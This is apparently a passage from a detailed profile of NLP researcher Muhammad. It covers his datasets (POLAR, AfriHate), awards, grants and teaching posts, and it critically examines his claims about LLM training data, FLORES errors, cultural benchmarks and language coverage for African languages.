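For *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) collected 110,650 texts in 22 languages from social media, news sites and forums. They chose topics that divided people in each place, such as the Tigray war in Ethiopia, elections and migration. Annotators decided whether each text was polarized. If it was, they marked the kind of division, such as political, ethnic or religious, and the rhetorical tactics, such as stereotyping, dehumanization or refusing to recognise another group's identity.

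A text can be polarized without containing an insult. All three annotators marked one sentence as polarized in which the speaker mentions a tan from Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to queue at the hospital. The sentence alludes to privileges that some people believe immigrants enjoy. Software needs a lot of local knowledge to recognise the allusion.

Of the 5,477 Hausa texts, 587 (11%) were polarized, the lowest share of any language. The highest was 91%, for Khmer. As with AfriHate, these shares reflect the search methods as well as the languages, and in some languages the team used LLMs to find more polarized texts before annotation. Simple accuracy is misleading for Hausa, because a program that never detected polarization would be right 89% of the time.

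Annotator agreement was 0.48 for Hausa but only 0.13 for Burmese. Naseem and colleagues argued that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity and cultural differences. This is plausible, but a single "correct" label is still a poor test of software when annotators agree so little.

Models were much better at detecting polarization than at describing it. On English, the best of six trained networks scored 79.6 for detection, 43.2 for identifying the kind of division and 49.0 for identifying the tactics.

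POLAR then became the dataset for a SemEval-2026 shared task. Muhammad calls it Task 6 in *News*, but the organisers' paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), shows that it was Task 9. The competition used nearly all of the dataset. The language counts in a participant's paper, *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), add up to 110,656, although it gives the total as 105,262. Muhammad also lists himself as a co-organiser of that year's Task 3, on more detailed sentiment analysis.

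### Honours since 2024

Muhammad lists six paper and task awards from 2024 and 2025 on *Awards & Recognitions*. He was first author of two of the winning works:

| Work | Honour | First author |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER | Best resource paper, ACL 2025 | Muhammad |
| SemEval-2025 Task 11 | Best task, SemEval 2025 | Muhammad |
| IrokoBench | Outstanding paper, NAACL 2025 | David Adelani |
| The State of Large Language Models for African Languages | Best paper, Deep Learning Indaba 2025 | Kedir Yassin Hussen |
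| BLEnD | Best non-archival paper, C3NLP workshop 2024 | Junho Myung |
| SemEval-2024 Task 1 | Honourable mention | Nedjma Ousidhoum |

ACL is the main international NLP conference, and the Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly African gathering on machine learning. The ACL Anthology lists Muhammad as 23rd of 27 authors on IrokoBench, a set of translated test questions in 17 African languages. He was second author on the SemEval-2024 task, in which participants ranked pairs of sentences in 14 languages, including Hausa, by how closely related their meanings were.

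The same awards page dates AfriHate's place on IRCAI's Global Top 100 list to 2025. This is probably a mistake, because IRCAI listed the project in 2022 and Muhammad's CV also refers to the 2022 list. The dataset was still in preparation at that time.

### The workshop and grants of 2026

Muhammad co-organised earlier editions of AfricaNLP and was general chair in 2026. AfricaNLP's *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026) also lists him as one of three program chairs, with Adelani and Constantine Lignos. The workshop took place in Rabat on 28 March. It received 56 submissions, published 30 in its proceedings and accepted another 14 for presentation only. Muhammad co-wrote two of the published papers, one on speech recognition and one on a chatbot for African travel services.

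In February 2026 he announced a $430,000 grant from the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a funding body that grew out of Masakhane. The grant, on which he is principal investigator, funds an annotation platform and a guide to creating datasets, called the playbook. *Awards & Recognitions* dates the grant to 2025, so it may have been awarded before he announced it.

According to Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way*, the playbook covers the whole process, from defining the task and designing labels to consent forms and licences. It is available in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili, French and Portuguese. The platform handles speech and text and calculates agreement between annotators. Annotators can work on a mobile phone, even offline, and upload their work when they have a connection, which would have helped some of the AfriSenti annotators.

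Muhammad and five colleagues organised a 90-minute session on both products at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos in August 2026. Masakhane's *AfricaNLP Playbook & Annotation Platform → accepted at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* describes the organisers as members of two Hub-funded teams at Bayero and Bahir Dar. It is unclear whether the $430,000 covers both teams.

Abdulmumin (2026), one of the organisers, reported that the audience had asked for ways to annotate data online while it stays on its owner's machines and to split large uploads into smaller parts, as well as support for sign languages. The team has since added a video recording feature that captures gestures. He also reported considerable use of the platform after the session, but gave no figures.

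Muhammad's other new grant is for a project on safety in conversations about mental health across languages and cultures. He announced on 20 February 2026 that OpenAI would fund it, but didn't give the amount. His collaborators include Adelani, Annie Lee, Siva Reddy and Tanmoy Chakraborty.

The money probably came from the programme described in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), which offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI didn't name the recipients, but the timing and subject fit. It invited work on how symptoms appear in particular cultures and on slang that automatic classifiers might miss.

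### Present posts

On his website, Muhammad describes himself as a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow and Advanced Research Fellow at Imperial, and as an assistant professor, or senior lecturer, at Bayero. He also has visiting posts at York St John University in England and at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) in Cameroon and South Africa. He calls himself a visiting professor at both institutions, but in *Bio* he gives his title as visiting lecturer.

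The AIMS posts involve short, intensive courses. He announced an NLP course in South Africa from 24 November to 12 December 2025, and a course on NLP and LLMs in Cameroon from 24 February to 14 March 2026. In February 2026 he was also teaching the first NLP fellowship at the Arewa Data Science Academy.

The AfricaNLP proceedings confirm that he was at Imperial in March 2026. For the Lagos session in August, both Masakhane and Abdulmumin gave only Bayero as his affiliation. This is weak evidence that he had left Imperial, because he has kept his Bayero post throughout the fellowship and Bayero was one of the project's two bases. A three-year term that began in January 2024 would end in early 2027.

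## His public argument about AI and African languages, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Muhammad told the journal *Science* about a friend who had announced the birth of his child on Facebook in Hausa. Facebook's automatic English translation read "my prostitute gave birth". *AI often mangles African languages* (Ravindran, 2023), an article on Masakhane and similar projects, opens with the story.

In a later talk, Muhammad gave the Hausa sentence as *Mun sami karuwa*, "we got new baby". The mistake probably comes from a missing hook on the k. In standard spelling, *ƙaruwa* means an increase, and by extension a new baby, while *karuwa* means a prostitute. Many people type a plain k for both, and readers work out the meaning from context.

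Muhammad's main complaint in the interview was the lack of data. Nobody could talk to Siri in Hausa, he said, because there was no dataset to train it. When he began his doctorate in 2018, researchers relied on sentiment data translated from English, which in his view did not represent the culture, values or knowledge of people in Nigeria. He also said there was no data for training software to recognise hate speech in African languages.

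By 2025, LLMs could write in Hausa and several other African languages. Muhammad now argued that the models misrepresented these languages and that their fluency hid the problem.

### "The Illusion of Inclusion"

Muhammad (2025) described a "triple gap" for African languages in *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a talk at Microsoft Research's Nairobi laboratory. The text used to train LLMs is scarce and full of errors, the tests used to evaluate them are unreliable, and the models lack cultural knowledge. Muhammad and Yimam (2026) repeated the first two points in *Open Data Collection Playbook and Annotation for African Languages* at EACL, a major European NLP conference, in March 2026.

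Muhammad co-wrote the main studies he cites for each gap. They generally support the direction of his argument, but several of his claims are stronger than the findings.

### Training data

Large language models first learn from large collections of text, mostly from the web. According to Muhammad, African languages make up about 30% of the world's languages but only 0.05% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

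His evidence on data quality comes from *Quality at a Glance* by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), published in a journal in 2022. They audited 205 collections, each covering one language or language pair, from five public datasets. Volunteers checked a random sample of up to 100 lines from each collection and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. They also marked wrong translations in translation data. In 87 collections less than half the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was.

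The 205 collections cover languages from around the world, though Muhammad presented the findings as being about African languages. Collections in African languages, including Somali, Oromo, Lingala and Wolof, were among the worst. Much of the text labelled Shona in one dataset was Kinyarwanda.

The audit is also better evidence about translation software than about LLMs. Of the 87 poor collections, 67 consisted of paired sentences for training translation systems. Developers pretrain language models on single-language collections, and 20 of the 99 in the audit were poor. The volunteers deliberately included the smallest collections, so the share in the full datasets is probably lower.

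The web pages date from 2020 or earlier, so the audit can't show what companies train on now. But one cause of the errors, poor language identification, remains. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), which Muhammad also co-authored, tested eight programs that identify the language of a text, a basic step in sorting web pages. It found that the programs still did poorly on many languages and that earlier tests had overestimated their accuracy.

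Kreutzer and colleagues warned of "representation washing", in which a dataset's long list of languages gives a sense of progress regardless of the quality of the text. Muhammad used the term in his talk, whose title makes much the same point.

### The FLORES test set

FLORES is a set of English sentences from Wikipedia with translations into about 200 languages. Researchers test a translation system by having it translate the sentences and scoring how closely its output matches the translations in the set. Errors in those translations can therefore make a system score higher or lower than it should.

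Muhammad co-authored *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), which covers the dataset's translations into Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. Native-speaking volunteers compared each translation with the English and corrected mistakes and unclear wording. Muhammad's slides list "Sesotho", a related language, in place of Northern Sotho.

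| Language | Development set (997 sentences) | Test set (1,012 sentences) | Edits per 100 words, development / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 corrected (63%) | 70 corrected (7%) | 19.2 / 40.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) | 22.4 / 21.2 |
| Xitsonga | no figures | 83 (8%) | – / 20.9 |
| isiZulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) | 17.2 / 23.6 |

The last column covers only the sentences that the volunteers corrected. It is unclear why they changed so many more Hausa sentences in one set than in the other.

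Some errors were serious. The Hausa translator had translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as "planned parents". The Hausa text also often lacked hooked letters, the same kind of omission that probably caused Facebook's error.

Muhammad said in both presentations that, because of the errors, model performance "has been misreported for years". The study doesn't show this, because the team only compared the old sentences with the corrected ones and did not rescore any translation system. The old versions scored between 57 and 76 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording on which identical texts score 100.

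The corrections may have little effect on published scores for Hausa. Researchers normally report results on the test set, where the edits affect only about 3% of the words if the uncorrected sentences are about as long as the corrected ones. The figure is about 5% for the isiZulu test set and about 12% for the Hausa development set, which researchers use while building a system.

He also said that the team had found machine-generated text, though the paper describes this only as a suspicion about the Hausa translations. Few sentences exactly matched new output from Google Translate, but both contained several of the same wrong word choices. If the suspicion is right, the test would have favoured systems that make the same mistakes as Google's.

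### Cultural knowledge

For the third gap, Muhammad used *BLEnD*, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. He said that GPT-4 scored about 79% on US culture but only 12% on Amharic and Hausa. One set of results in *BLEnD* (2024) shows a smaller difference, with GPT-4 scoring 83 for the United States, 46 for Hausa and 26 for Amharic. The source of the 12% figure is unclear, but the difference is large in both sets.

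The gap has since narrowed. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition based on the same questions, GPT-4.1 scored 95 for the United States, 79 for Hausa and 77 for Amharic. The best team scored 98 for Hausa. These scores appear to come from multiple-choice questions, which are easier than written-answer questions. The questions had also been public since 2024, so some systems may have seen the answers in training.

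### What the count of 42 languages means

Muhammad and Yimam told the EACL audience that today's LLMs support only 42 African languages and do not support the other 98%. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Muhammad co-wrote, is the source of both figures.

The survey counts a language as "supported" if it is on the language list of at least one of ten models, even if the model doesn't work well in it. Four of the ten are older multilingual models, such as mBERT and the translation model NLLB-200, and six are small models specialised for African languages. None is a large general-purpose model like GPT-4. Hussen and colleagues also looked at GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and other LLMs, but found no clear documentation of which languages most of them covered. The figure of 42 is therefore a poor measure of language support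 in today's LLMs.

The list also includes Oromo twice and omits 16 languages that the survey elsewhere marks as supported by NLLB-200, such as Lingala, Ewe and Kikuyu. Correcting both mistakes gives 57 languages. This is still under 3% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, so the broad conclusion still holds for the models counted.

Chamisa (2026) stretched the figure further in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, concluding from it that over 98% of African languages are essentially invisible to moderation systems. The survey did not examine any moderation systems. Chamisa, who disclosed that he builds moderation technology, may still be right about the problem, but he needs other evidence.

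### Newer models

Muhammad argued in Nairobi that small models trained on African data outperform general LLMs on many African-language tasks, and that developers should cover more languages before making models larger. This was a reasonable reading of the results for GPT-4o and models of its generation. But company models were improving fast, as one of his own papers shows.

Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024), in *Uhura*, had two English tests translated into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu. One consists of school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance, and checks whether a model chooses the true answer. Professional translators did the work, and a coordinator for each language reviewed it. The percentages of correct answers were:

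| Model | Science, English | Science, African average | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 40.3 | 75.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 | 94.9 | 49.5 | 81.9 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| o1-preview | 99.5 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 69.3 |

On the science questions in Hausa, GPT-4 scored 24.6, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a year and a half later, scored 90.8. The truthfulness gap also shrank but was still 13 points. OpenAI funded the work and employs three of the 14 authors, which is a reason for some caution about results that favour its models.

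Bayes and colleagues concluded that models are more prone to false claims in African languages, but their test can't fully separate this tendency from failure to understand the question. Translators also interpreted some questions differently, and many of the questions concern the United States and Europe.

Evaluations from 2026 also show a smaller gap for some company models. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about pictures of African life in 15 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered written questions about as well in the African languages as in English. Models with public weights did much worse, and larger versions were often no better in African languages than smaller ones. This partly supports Muhammad's view that size alone is not enough.

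In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, published in October 2026, every model tested did better on average in English than in African languages. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 did relatively well, and Gemini sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation into African languages was the hardest task. Much stronger models are already available, so these results may understate what current models can do.

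LLMs also cost more to use and answer more slowly in Hausa and Amharic than in English, because they process text in short pieces called tokens and both languages need more of them. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Hausa needs about 1.35 times as many tokens as English in a newer OpenAI system, down from 1.74 in an older one. Amharic still needs more than seven times as many in the newer system, but only about 2.5 times as many in Google's Gemma 4.

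So the gap has narrowed considerably for some of the larger African languages, at least in the best models from companies. These tests cover at most a few dozen languages, and most of the other 2,000 remain untested. Muhammad's broader claim about them is probably right, even though the count of 42 is a poor measure of it.

### Speakers in charge of the data

As a remedy, Muhammad and Yimam argue that the people who speak a language "must drive how their data is collected, labeled, and validated". The playbook and annotation platform from Muhammad's Masakhane Hub project are meant to make this practical.

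The FLORES corrections are good evidence that speakers find errors that others miss. But people had also translated and reviewed the original FLORES, at least officially. Reviewers of the first version checked a 20% sample in each language and accepted translations that scored at least 90 out of 100. Involving speakers is not enough without thorough checking. Some checks don't need speakers. In the web audit, people who did not know a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether lines from one dataset were correct.

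Cost and scale are harder problems. If the $147,000 grant for AfriHate paid for all 90,437 tweets, each cost about $1.60. The whole dataset probably contains a few million tokens, while Hussen and colleagues say most LLMs are trained on over a trillion. Speakers can't realistically produce or check that much text by hand.

They can produce enough to test models and adapt existing ones. Ravindran reports that David Adelani and colleagues found about 2,000 translated sentences were enough to adapt a multilingual model to translate news in a new language. *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (Chair, 2026) describes plans at the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which Chair leads, to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in total. Funders include the Gates Foundation and Google.org. The collection would still leave out most African languages.

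Speakers also disagree, as the Oromo annotators for AfriSenti did. For Afri-MCQA, an experienced speaker of each language discussed problems with the annotators, and the project team decided when they couldn't agree. This produces a single answer, but someone still has to decide whose judgement counts, especially where dialects or spellings differ.

Another difficulty is misuse. AfriSenti's restrictions on state and commercial use can't stop someone who ignores them, and a company could use community data to build products that do little for the community. Masakhane has kept its data open because its members think the benefits, including better products from large companies, outweigh the risks. At EACL, Muhammad and Yimam asked the audience how communities can keep control of their data, but their slides offer no full answer.

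Open data seems to have helped company products. Jade Abbott, a co-founder of Masakhane, told *Science* in 2023 that Google Translate had reached reasonable quality in some African languages with a lot of effort from people in Masakhane. She also said that Meta's 200-language model did poorly in some of the languages it claimed to cover, and worried that publicity about it would make the problem look solved. Muhammad made a similar argument two years later.

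### Safety questions

Muhammad's work addresses three safety questions, the first of which is content moderation. He told *Science* that he hoped his data would make online spaces safer for speakers of African languages, and AfriHate later supplied labelled hate speech in 15 of these languages. Chamisa gives a recent example of why such data is needed. A TikTok moderator in Kenya who spoke Amharic also had to judge videos in languages he didn't understand, such as Luo and Kikuyu. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and removed it if many people had.

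The second is truthfulness, which he studied as a co-author of Uhura. The third is mental health, the subject of the project OpenAI agreed to fund in 2026.

These questions all concern harm to people who use AI or social media in African languages. In the *Science* interview and his slides from Nairobi and EACL, Muhammad took no position on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.
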